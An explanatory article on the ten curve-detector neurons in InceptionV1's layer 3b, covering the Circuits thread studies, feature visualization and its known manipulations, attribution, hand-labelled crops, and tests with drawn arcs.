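# Curve detectors and curve circuits in InceptionV1

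## The network, the ten neurons and the claims made about them

A curve detector is a unit in a visual system, biological or artificial, that responds when a curved line or edge with a particular orientation appears in its part of the image. InceptionV1, a neural network that researchers at Google and two American universities built in 2014 to name the objects in photographs, contains ten such units. In 2020 and 2021 Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published two articles about these ten neurons. They examined which images make the neurons respond, traced the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that produce the response, and then built a small imitation whose weights they set by hand. They used these neurons to investigate whether a single neuron in a trained network can stand for something a person can name, and whether a person can read a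 network's weights as an algorithm.

### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network its authors entered in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network takes a colour image 224 pixels square and returns a score for each category, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". Training consisted of showing it labelled photographs and adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The labels named objects and never mentioned curves, and nothing in the training objective rewarded a neuron for detecting a curve.

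Most of the network consists of convolutional layers. Each layer receives a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers and produces another stack. Write $h_a(x,y)$ for the output of neuron $a$ at position $(x,y)$. A neuron $b$ in the next layer first computes

$$z_b(x,y) = \beta_b + \sum_a \sum_{i,j} W_{a\to b}(i,j)\; h_a(x+i,\,y+j)$$

and then outputs $\max(0, z_b)$. Here $\beta_b$ is a constant, the bias, and $W_{a\to b}$ is a small square of weights with one entry for each relative position. The same square applies at every point of the image, so a neuron that responds to a pattern in one corner responds to it equally in the middle. The sum $z_b$ is the pre-activation. The step that replaces negative values with zero is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), and it follows every convolution in InceptionV1. An output of zero does not reveal whether a neuron narrowly failed to fire or whether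 the image strongly inhibited it, which is why researchers often look at the pre-activation instead.

Because the weights are shared, "neuron" in this literature means one set of weights together with the grid of outputs it produces. By that count InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons. The curve neurons are in the layer mixed3b, or 3b for short, which has 480 neurons. Each is evaluated at 28 × 28 positions, so the ten curve neurons produce 7,840 numbers for every photograph. A label such as 3b:379 gives the layer and the neuron's number within it.

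A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the photograph that its output depends on. Neurons deeper in the network have larger receptive fields because they combine the outputs of neurons that each already cover a patch. The table below lists the layers up to 4a, with sizes from Szegedy and colleagues' description of the architecture. The receptive fields are calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths, and each is the largest patch that any neuron in the layer can cover.

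| Layer | Filters | Neurons | Positions | Receptive field | What many of its neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 pixels | edges at one orientation (Gabor filters), colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 | edges, with less regard to exact position or which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 | lines, tiny curves, corners |
| 3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 256 | 28×28 | 59 | early curves, small circles, triangles |
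| 3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 480 | 28×28 | 91 | curves, object boundaries, fur |
| 4a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 512 | 14×14 | 171 | spirals, three-dimensional shapes |

Neurons that respond to curves of some kind appear in four of these layers, from conv2d2 to 4a. The ten in 3b are the cleanest. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the radius of the curves they respond to as around 60 pixels. A circle of that size is 120 pixels across, wider than the 91-pixel receptive field, so a curve neuron detects an arc and never a whole circle.

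From 3a onward, each layer splits into four branches that process the same input in parallel. Three apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters respectively, and the fourth takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood and then applies 1×1 filters. The layer then stacks the four sets of outputs. In 3b the 5×5 branch holds only 96 of the 480 neurons, yet Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons there. These include detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as the ten plain curve detectors. The researchers put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. Filter size may be part of the reason, since larger filters suit larger shapes, but they doubted it was the whole reason, because the 5×5 branch of 3a contains no curve neurons and specialises in colour.

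To save computation, the branch first reduces the 256 outputs of 3a to 32 with 1×1 filters, then applies the 5×5 filters. By "the weights" from a 3a neuron to a curve neuron, the researchers mean the product of these two sets of weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this product leaves out the ReLU between the two steps.

### Do single neurons mean anything?

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues use "feature" for any quantity the network computes from the input. In practice, they mean a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. The simplest case is a single neuron. A feature is meaningful if it responds to a property a person could put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

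Introductory accounts of deep learning often describe a hierarchy of such features, in which edges combine into parts and parts into objects. By 2020 a small literature had described apparently meaningful neurons, and another had questioned them. Some sceptics argued that image classifiers rely mainly on texture, on local structure or on patterns too faint for people to notice. Others held that interpretable neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread the neurons they thought they understood. Olah and colleagues complained that the two sides were hard to bring together, partly because the field lacked the vocabulary. A neuron that detects a texture common on dogs may fire on nearly the same photographs as a neuron that detects dogs, and few people had stated precisely how to tell them apart.

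Both camps could also agree that some neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all three. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting weights, because the weight between two neurons that each respond to five things represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

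Olah and colleagues attributed at least some of these neurons to superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so features can share neurons with little confusion as long as they rarely occur together. In their example, layer 4c has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads its signal over neurons that respond mainly to dogs.

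The open question was whether any neuron beyond the first layers is meaningful in a strict sense, or whether those that seem meaningful turn out not to be when examined closely. Nobody in this dispute could claim that every neuron is meaningful, and the OpenAI group did not.

### Why curves, and how the study appeared

The group chose curves because they are a modest step beyond edges, and most researchers already agree that the first layer of a vision network learns Gabor filters, which detect edges at one orientation. A program can draw arcs of any radius, orientation and colour, which makes controlled tests easy. Only a few layers separate 3b from the pixels, so researchers can trace every connection back to the image. The task is also hard enough to be interesting. The group considered detecting curves across varied natural photographs to be arguably an unsolved problem in classical computer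 vision, in which people design the detection rules themselves.

These reasons make curve detectors a good test case, but also a favourable one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article on a stranger family of neurons in the same network, concedes that curve detectors are natural to find in a vision system and that researchers had already discovered them in the visual cortex of animals. Success with curves therefore shows less about the network's other neurons than success with ten neurons picked at random would. The group's stated ambition was accordingly modest. They would count it as a substantial step to persuade sceptics that curve detectors at least exist, and they also saw value in stating the disagreement more precisely.

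The study appeared in the online journal Distill, as part of a series called the Circuits thread. Its premise was that a group of people could go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and try to understand each one and its connections. *Zoom In* opened the thread on 10 March 2020 with three claims, presented as speculative: that features are the basic unit of neural networks, that weights join them into circuits that people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. An overview of the first five layers came next, and the first article on the curve neurons, about their behaviour, followed later in 2020. The second, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), came out on 30 January 2021 and covered the weights and the hand-written imitation.

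Distill intended threads for earlier-stage work than its full papers, with short articles and invited commentary by experts from neighbouring fields. People who had written previous articles in a thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The articles are best read as careful exploratory research, published quickly with code and interactive figures that let others check it, and not as results that have passed hostile review.

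The research had begun in mid-2018, when Olah noticed that the curve neurons formed a family and started plotting their responses to rotated curves. Cammarata then did most of the detailed investigation. They first estimated that understanding the family would take a week, but it took months, and what began as one paper became a planned series of three, on behaviour, circuits and a comparison between models. Distill's list of the thread's articles still describes a series of three but includes only the first two.

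### Four claims

The group wrote that it is fairly easy to show that an image reliably contains a curve when one of these neurons fires strongly. They expected people to contest four stronger claims, which they called causality, generality, purity and family.

The causality claim is that the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany curves. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, which have numerals and hands as well as curved edges. If the neuron responded to the numerals or hands, but not to a bare arc drawn by a program at the same orientation, the claim would be false. Sceptics raise the same doubt about detectors for more complex things, such as textures and dogs.

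The claim of generality is that a curve neuron responds to curves with a wide range of radii and ignores what the group called cosmetic properties, namely colour, brightness and texture. A neuron that fired for a dark arc on a pale background but not for the same arc with the shades reversed would refute this, as would one that responded only to a radius of exactly 60 pixels. The claim excludes orientation, because each neuron is supposed to be selective for it.

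The purity claim is that the neurons are not polysemantic, meaning that they have no meaningful second function. A counterexample would be a kind of image with no curve in it, perhaps a patch of fur, that regularly activated one of the neurons for reasons unconnected with curvature. This claim is the hardest to establish because no one can show a neuron every possible image. Olah and colleagues granted in *Zoom In* that their arguments could not fully rule out a rare secondary case, and claimed only that any other stimulus must be rare or must produce weaker activations. What counts as a second function is also partly a matter of judgment. The neurons respond weakly to straight edges and angles, which the group treated as a natural by-product of how the network computes curvature. That is reasonable if the weights support this explanation, but without the weights, a defender could explain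 away almost any weak response by saying that the image was somewhat like a curve.

Under the heading of family the group claimed that the ten neurons detect one and the same thing at different orientations and that together they cover the full circle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let $f(x)$ be the list of the ten neurons' responses at one position of an image $x$, and let $g$ be a rotation by one step of the family, which would be 36 degrees if the ten were evenly spaced. The family is equivariant if

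$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x),$$

where $g$ turns the image on the left-hand side and moves each response along to the next neuron on the right-hand side. Turning the picture should have the same effect as relabelling the neurons. They say that this holds at least approximately.

The family claim could be wrong in two ways. A neuron might not respond to its neighbour's favourite images after they are rotated into its own orientation, or there might be an orientation to which none of the ten responds much. The group's own plots showed signs of the second problem, with two large angular gaps and some smaller ones between neighbouring neurons. The group pointed out that 3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, a model that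 re-expresses a layer's activity in terms of learned features, and found further curve features at orientations that the neurons miss. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the neurons' coverage as coarse. If "span all orientations" means that the family leaves no orientation uncovered, the ten neurons alone do not quite do so.

Several of the experiments required a person to sort images by hand. The researchers ran these only on 3b:379, expecting the results to hold for its rotated copies. The evidence that the other nine neurons are pure therefore depends partly on the claim that all ten form a family.

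## Which images make a curve neuron fire

The group studied two kinds of images that make a curve neuron fire: images optimised by a program to do so, and photographs from ImageNet. They optimised images for all ten neurons, but most of their work with photographs concerns 3b:379.

### Images optimised from noise

Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described the technique in *Feature Visualization* (2017), using the same network. A program starts from an image of random noise and runs it through the network. It then computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, which gives the change in activation for a slight change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation. The program repeats this hundreds of times while the weights stay fixed. If $f(x)$ is the neuron's activation on an image $x$, added up over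 all positions, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\nabla_x f(r(x_t)),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $r$ shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random.

Without $r$ or some other constraint, gradient ascent fills the image with noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron strongly but do not occur in photographs. Few of these patterns still excite it strongly after a small shift or rotation. Fine patterns also form more slowly if the program adjusts the image's spatial frequencies, rescaled to have equal energy, instead of its pixels. Some researchers train a second network to produce realistic pictures and search only among those. The results look like photographs, but it is unclear which parts come from the neuron under study and which from the second network.

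Every image the group optimised for a curve neuron contained curves, at a different orientation for each neuron. The two sides of the curve usually have bright, opposite hues, which the group read as a preference for a change of colour at the boundary. Short lines also cross the curve at right angles (the combing effect). Olah and colleagues treat these images as evidence of causation, arguing that everything in the final image was added because it made the neuron fire more. A photograph of a clock doesn't support the same inference, because it contains numerals and hands whether or not they affect the neuron. The random shifts and frequency scaling used in the optimisation also shape the image, but neither favours arcs, so the curve almost certainly comes from the neuron.

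A single run produces one image, which may represent only part of what excites a neuron. The optimised image for 4a:143, for example, has eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might conclude that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. To check for this, the program can optimise several images at once and reward them for differing from one another. For each image $a$ it computes a table, the Gram matrix $G^a$, whose entry

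$$G^a_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y)\,h_j(x,y)$$

measures how strongly neurons $i$ and $j$ of a layer fire at the same positions. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these tables, summed over all pairs of images:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G^b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G^b)\rVert}.$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens a table into one long list. The program maximises $C$ together with the neuron's activation. For 4a:143, some of the resulting images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. For the polysemantic neuron 4e:55, the images included cats, foxes and cars. For the curve neurons, the images were still all curves.

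The group called this strong evidence that the curve neurons are not polysemantic in the usual sense of responding about equally to different things. It is weaker evidence against a minor second function, because each image in the batch still has to excite the neuron strongly, so a stimulus that produces only a weak response would not appear. The group acknowledged that a neuron might behave quite differently away from its maximum, or respond weakly to a second class of images. The diversity term also has a known fault: it can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ.

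### Networks altered to produce misleading images

Later researchers showed that an optimised image can misrepresent what a neuron does on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this on InceptionV1 itself. They took a unit $F$ in the last layer that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to something else, such as doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image, including the half-finished images along the way. With a large constant $k$, they wired these into a new unit

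$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k).$$

On a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term vanishes and $A$ equals $F$. On an optimised image, $E$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualization produces a doughnut. When the researchers replaced every unit in the last layer this way, InceptionV1's classification accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

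The doughnut image does make unit $A$ fire, so it is still true that the contents of an optimised image cause the activation. But we can't infer from that image how the unit responds to photographs. For the curve neurons, that inference also needs separate support, although an optimised image could only mislead us in this way if the network had a component that recognises optimised images, and nothing in ordinary training would reward it for developing one.

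Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unaltered network. They optimised ten images for each of ten class units in the last layer, and compared the activations these images caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. Layer 3b is in that part of the network, but the result does not transfer directly to its neurons. The researchers tested only class units, because the correct answer for a class unit is known in advance, and class units are many more layers from the pixels than curve neurons are. The equivalent test for 3b:379 would be to check whether its optimised image excites the same neurons in 3a as photographs of curves do.

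The researchers also backed the experiments with a proof. Suppose someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them, and tries to predict its value on other images. For any method of prediction, there is a function with the same extremes on which the method does no better than always guessing the midpoint. This is true even if the person knows that the function is piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is. The proof covers the worst case, and the researchers leave open how often training produces such functions. They recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside other methods such as photographs. On that advice, the optimised curves are a good reason to suspect that the ten neurons detect curves, but confirming it takes other evidence.

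Comparing photographs with optimised images does reveal some manipulations. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrained existing networks without adding any parts to them. They changed a neuron's response only in the region of unnatural images through which the optimisation passes, so that its gradients led to a picture they had chosen. After they retrained the classifier ResNet-50, the optimised image for its "wolf spider" unit had a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball, and the network's accuracy fell by one percentage point. The photographs that excited the unit most were still mostly of the right kind, although the top one showed a Dalmatian. If someone had tampered with 3b:379 in this way, its optimised images would not resemble the photographs that excite it most, but they do.

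Optimised images and the most exciting photographs can also mislead when they agree. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, so that both changed together. They did this by raising the neurons' responses to every image close to a few target photographs. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, however, the ranking of photographs by activation changed only a little overall. Someone who looked at photographs from the whole range of activations, as the OpenAI group did, would therefore have had a better chance of noticing the change than someone who looked only at the top few. The attack also left the sets of weights that matter most to each neuron largely intact, but Nanfack and colleagues then designed a second attack to change those sets. Nobody had a motive to do any of this to InceptionV1,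 so the attacks give no particular reason to doubt the curve neurons. They do show that optimised images and a handful of top photographs are not enough evidence on their own.

### Photographs at every level of activation

People also learn more about a unit from photographs than from optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments in which people guessed which of two photographs would strongly excite a unit. Participants did better after seeing other photographs that excite the unit than after seeing optimised images.

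The group ran ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the pre-activation of 3b:379 on crops the size of its receptive field. The mean was about −200, well below the neuron's threshold, and the neuron fired on about 11% of the crops. Among the positive values the distribution is close to exponential. The frequency of an activation $a$ falls off as $e^{-a/\lambda}$ for some constant $\lambda$, so each further increase of a fixed size makes an activation rarer by the same factor, and strong activations are very rare.

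The group then sampled crops at random from each part of this range and laid them side by side.

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | What the crops typically contain |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves resembling the neuron's optimised image |
| Weakly positive | imperfect curves: too flat, slightly off orientation, or with some other defect |
| Near zero | straight lines or no arc at all, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
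| Strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation |

In the bottom row, crops without any curve leave the neuron near its threshold or moderately below it, while clear curves facing the wrong way push it furthest below. We wouldn't expect this from a neuron that responded to clocks or to busy images in general. This suggests that the weights compare curve orientations with one another.

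### Attribution, and the worry about clocks

Sampling crops by activation still doesn't separate features that occur together, such as a clock's rim and its numerals. The neuron gives one number for the whole crop, and that number doesn't show which part of the crop produced it.

The group answered this with attribution, which divides a neuron's pre-activation among the neurons of the layer before. Researchers disagree about how to do this across many layers, but across a single layer the pre-activation is a weighted sum, and the natural share of each input is its own term in that sum. For neuron $b$ in 3b, at position $(x,y)$, the share of neuron $a$ in 3a at relative position $(i,j)$ is

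$$A_a(i,j) = W_{a\to b}(i,j)\; h_a(x+i,\,y+j).$$

Layer 3a has 256 neurons at each of 5 × 5 positions, so each crop has 6,400 contributions to the pre-activation. A 3a neuron with activation 50 and weight 0.4 adds 20 to the pre-activation, and one with activation 100 and weight −0.3 subtracts 30.

The group next took the absolute value of every share, so that the 20 and the 30 both count as large influences. They then applied feature visualization, which optimises a new image to excite each 3a neuron, at its own position, in proportion to the size of its share. They drew this image in grey on a transparent background so that readers could compare it with the original photograph. It is a sketch of what the 3a neurons detected in that crop, limited to what influenced 3b:379.

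These sketches were curves and lines that followed the curves in the photographs. The group concluded that the neuron was responding to the curves themselves and not to something that merely accompanies them. On this account, clocks excite 3b:379 because they have round edges.

Because of the absolute value, the sketch does not separate what excited the neuron from what inhibited it. The shares also do not add up exactly to the true pre-activation, because the combined weights ignore one ReLU. The final step is itself a feature visualization of 3a neurons, so it depends on those neurons detecting what they appear to detect. The 6,400 shares do not depend on this step, so a sceptic could ignore the sketches and check which 3a neurons have the largest shares on photographs of clocks.

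### Eight hundred crops sorted by hand

To test the neuron against a person's judgment, Cammarata sorted more than 800 crops into four classes without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The group had divided the activation range into bins 100 units wide and drawn the same number of crops at random from each. The definitions were:

- *Curve*: a curve with an orientation similar to the neuron's optimised image, extending across most of the width of the crop.
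- *Imperfect curve*: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat, being slightly off orientation or having an angle that interrupts the arc.
- *Unrelated*: no curve.
- *Opposing curve*: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

A person who could not see the activations labeled the crops. Nearly all the crops that made 3b:379 fire strongly were labeled as curves, and the other classes replaced curves as the activation fell.

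However, sampling equally from each bin misrepresents how often each case occurs. When the group weighted the labels by how common each activation is in ImageNet, the strong activations became invisible on the plot, and most crops labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The neuron therefore seemed to miss most curves, which the group attributed at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. For that reason, they gave no precision-recall curve, which would have shown the share of the neuron's firings that contain a curve (precision) and the share of curves on which it fires (recall).

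As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 crops in a million contain a clear curve at the right orientation and that the neuron fires strongly on all of them. If the labeller wrongly marks as curves 1% of the 890,000 crops on which the neuron is silent, that adds 8,900 false curves. The measured recall is then 1,000 out of 9,900, or about 10%, even though the neuron missed nothing. The group's worry was reasonable, but the same problem means that their data can't show how many real curves 3b:379 misses.

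### Weighting each activation by its size

The group proposed a different measure of how much each part of the activation range matters. They multiplied each activation $a$ by its probability $p(a)$, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average output. Crops on which the neuron doesn't fire contribute nothing, and a crop with activation 500 counts ten times as much as one with activation 50. For an exponential distribution with mean $\lambda$, the share of firings above a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/\lambda}$, while the share of total output above $t$ is $(1+t/\lambda)\,e^{-t/\lambda}$. Activations above $3\lambda$ therefore make up about 5% of firings and 20% of the output.

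The table applies the measure to 10,000 imaginary crops. Its figures are made up, but they agree with the neuron's firing rate of 11% and with the group's final result.

| Activation | Crops | Total output | Labelled curve or imperfect curve | Output from those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,900 | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| 50 | 900 | 45,000 | 180 | 9,000 |
| 250 | 180 | 45,000 | 144 | 36,000 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
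| All | 10,000 | 100,000 | 344 of the 1,100 that fire | 55,000 |

In this example, curves make up 31% of the crops that make the neuron fire but 55% of its total output. The group also reported 55% for curves and imperfect curves together on the real data.

The researchers considered the measure conservative because of the pooling between 3b and 4a. There the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so strong activations influence the later layers by more than their share of the average. The researchers had a good reason to favour strong activations, since a neuron affects the rest of the network only through its output, but no single weighting is correct for every purpose. A critic could also object that they moved to this weighting after the plain frequencies had made the neuron look unimpressive.

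### The other 45%

Labelling error probably explains part of the remaining 45%. The curves are faint in many of the crops that activate the neuron weakly, and after hundreds of images Cammarata began to see afterimages, which made it hard to tell whether a subtle curve was in the crop or in his own vision. Because he labelled the same number of crops from every bin, each label in the weak bins represents a very large number of photographs, so a few doubtful labels there can noticeably change the 55% figure.

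When the group applied attribution to crops that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, the sketches often contained a curve. Their preferred explanation was that 3b:379 was responding to subtle curves, and they suggested that it was a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the inputs with the largest weights into 3b:379 are mostly earlier curve and line detectors. Whenever those neurons cause it to fire, the sketch will look like a curve, whether they responded to a faint arc or to a chance arrangement of texture. The sketch therefore shows that the activation came through the expected inputs, but not whether the photograph contains a curve. A better test would be to erase the supposed arc from the photograph and see whether the activation disappears.

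Some of the 45% must be real responses to things other than curves. For example, straight edges that weakly excite the neuron belong in the "unrelated" class by definition. The group also accepted that noisy images sometimes make the neuron misfire. None of the crops they describe points to a coherent second category, such as fur or faces, which would most weaken the claim of purity.

A second labeller would help separate these explanations. Cammarata did not know the activations, but he knew the hypothesis, had studied the neuron's optimised images and was an author of the article. If someone without that background sorted the same crops, the rate of disagreement would help estimate the labelling error in each bin. Disagreement concentrated among the weak activations would support the group's reading. If both people agreed that most of the weakly activating crops contain no curve, misfires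 would be a more likely explanation than faint curves. Mixing in crops chosen for an unrelated neuron, without the labeller's knowledge, would also indicate how often a person reports a curve at this orientation in an ordinary photograph. A second labeller could not settle how flat an arc can be and still count as a curve, and the line between "imperfect" and "unrelated" directly affects the 55%.

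### Tracing curves with the neurons

The group also built a prototype that uses the curve neurons to trace curves in photographs, a task with applications in aerial and medical imaging. The simplest version applies the attribution sketch to a whole picture. It extracts lines and curves fairly cleanly but adds spurious perpendicular lines because of combing. Another version adjusts the parameters of a spline, a smooth curve defined by a few numbers, instead of pixels, so its output is an equation for the curve. They combined this version with a method that finds groups of neurons that fire together on many pictures of butterflies. The resulting procedure locates a butterfly in a new picture and fits splines to it. They did not compare the prototype in detail with existing curve-tracing programs, and thought classical algorithms tuned to the task would probably do better.

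## Tests with drawn curves

### Rotated photographs

Photographs are not labeled with the orientation of the curves in them, so they are hard to use for measuring a neuron's sensitivity to orientation. To get around this, the group collected ImageNet images that excite one curve neuron, rotated them through successive angles, and recorded how all ten neurons responded at each angle.

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* calls such plots a standard method in neuroscience, where researchers have used them to record, for example, how a cell in a cat's visual cortex fires as an edge rotates. A joint tuning curve showed all ten neurons on the same axes. Each neuron had a bell-shaped peak around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started.

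This tests the family claim directly. The neuron used to choose the images is bound to respond to them before any rotation, so its own peak is weak evidence. The evidence comes from the other nine neurons, because choosing the images this way did not guarantee that those neurons would respond at any angle.

Units in convolutional networks don't always have a single clean tuning peak. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks* (2016) tested the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 with a wire-like object rotated about its vertical axis. The units typically had tuning curves with several peaks, while most neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual pathway, had one narrow peak for such objects. The comparison with the curve neurons is loose, because rotating an object in depth changes its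 outline, whereas rotating a photograph in its own plane preserves the shapes in it.

Rotating an image does not separate a curve from the things that appear with it. Rotating a picture of a clock also rotates its numerals, so ten neurons that detected rotated numerals could produce the same ten peaks.

### Arcs of known radius and orientation

The group wrote a program to draw curves so that they could change the curve and nothing else. They took the idea from research on biological neurons, which often uses drawn shapes. For instance, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) tested each cell they recorded in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, with 366 shapes built from convex and concave pieces.

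The program draws an arc with a given orientation and radius. The group ran it over a grid of orientations and radii, recorded a neuron's response to each arc, and plotted the responses as a heatmap. Orientation is on the horizontal axis and radius increases up the vertical axis, so the arcs near the top are almost straight.

The neurons' strongest responses to the drawn curves were 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. The arcs that caused these responses had about the same orientation and curvature as the arc in each neuron's optimised image.

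A rough calculation shows how unusual this is. Suppose a neuron is silent on 89% of crops, and its activation on the other 11% follows an exponential distribution with mean $\lambda$, which is approximately true of 3b:379. Its average over all crops is $0.11\lambda$, and its variance is

$$0.11 \times 2\lambda^2 - (0.11\lambda)^2 \approx 0.21\lambda^2,$$

so one standard deviation is about $0.46\lambda$. A response 24 standard deviations above the average is then about $11\lambda$. The share of crops that reach this level is $0.11\,e^{-11}$, or roughly one in half a million. The estimate relies on the exponential pattern continuing far into the tail, where there are few examples to check it against. Even so, a simple drawing seems to excite the neuron about as much as the rarest photographs do.

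The neurons' responses to drawn curves are good evidence for the causality claim. The drawings contain no numerals, clock hands or other objects, so a neuron that responded only to things that usually appear with curves would not have activated.

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment. Gorton did so in 2024 with a version of InceptionV1 rewritten for PyTorch, a different software framework. She first had to correct small differences from the original in one normalisation step, which had significantly changed the network's behaviour. *Structuring Sparsity* repeated the sweep over orientation in 2026. The original group used drawn arcs again in *Curve Circuits* to compare the trained neurons with the hand-written ones.

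### Why the responses form a triangle

The strong responses in a neuron's heatmap fill a rough triangle, wide at the bottom, where the arcs are tightly curved, and narrowing towards the top. The group explained this by the range of orientations in each arc. A tight arc bends through many directions within the neuron's field of view, while a flat one hardly changes direction.

The effect follows from elementary geometry. Take an arc of radius $r$ that crosses a window of width $w$, with its two ends on opposite sides. Lines from the centre of the circle to the two ends form an angle $\varphi$, and half of that angle has the sine $(w/2)/r$. The direction of the arc turns through the same angle, so

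$$\varphi = 2\arcsin\frac{w}{2r}.$$

In a window 32 pixels wide, an arc with a radius of 32 pixels turns through 60 degrees. At a radius of 64 pixels it turns through about 29 degrees, and at 160 pixels through about 11.5 degrees.

If a neuron responded whenever some part of the arc ran in its preferred direction, the arc could rotate by $\varphi/2$ either way before that direction disappeared from the window. In the illustration, the neuron would respond over a range of 60 degrees to the tightest arc and 11.5 degrees to the flattest, plus some fixed tolerance. For large radii, $\varphi$ is close to $w/r$ radians, so the range shrinks in proportion to the curvature and the region narrows to a tip.

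In real neurons, some parts of the window matter more than others, and directions far from the preferred one inhibit the neuron. The formula leaves this out but still gives a sensible answer for 3b. An arc of radius 60 that crossed the full 91-pixel receptive field would turn through about 99 degrees, so it would still contain the preferred direction when it was up to 49 degrees off. Some of the photographs that left 3b:379 near its threshold had curves about 45 degrees off. The agreement may be partly luck, since 91 pixels is the largest possible field and the neuron probably depends less on its outer parts.

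The triangle supports the claim of generality across radius, because the neuron responds to a wide range of radii. It also means that one neuron's output mixes radius with orientation, so a tight arc that is slightly misaligned and a flatter arc at a different angle can produce the same activation. The whole family carries more information, since a tight arc should excite more of the neighbouring neurons than a flat one.

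### Streaks in the heatmap

Thin, irregular streaks, which the group called wisps, run through the triangles, and the response changes abruptly along them. Neighbouring points on the heatmap represent arcs that a person could barely tell apart, yet the neuron's responses to them can differ by several standard deviations. By the approximation above, five standard deviations is more than twice the neuron's average response when it fires.

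The group concluded that the curve neurons are fragile. They found the same problem in other families of neurons, as early as the edge detectors in conv2d1. If the problem begins that early, it may come partly from the first layer, which moves its filters two pixels at a time, so a small shift in an edge can change how the edge lines up with them. This is a conjecture, and the streaks in the heatmaps aren't enough to confirm it.

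The streaks limit the generality claim. Radius and orientation predict the overall region in which a neuron fires, but they do not reliably predict its response to a particular arc. The neuron's output to later layers depends partly on details a viewer would not notice.

The problem is probably worse than the heatmaps suggest, because they vary only two properties. A crop 91 pixels square in three colours consists of 24,843 numbers, and the group expected a search through all of them to find more damaging changes. An adversarial attack is a search of this kind for a slight change to an image that makes a network misbehave. The group proposed studying attacks on individual neurons in the early layers, where a researcher can trace the whole circuit back to the pixels, or extract the important part and study it alone. This might help to explain how to make such neurons more robust.

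*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports similar fragility in neurons of the primate inferotemporal cortex, about six stages of processing into the brain. The researchers altered the response at a recording site by making changes to photographs that people barely notice. These changes had size 1 on a scale where switching one pixel from black to white counts as 1.73. The researchers concluded that a single neuron's preference for a category of object is "not a locally stable functional property" and that terms such as "object detector" are insufficient for understanding these neurons.

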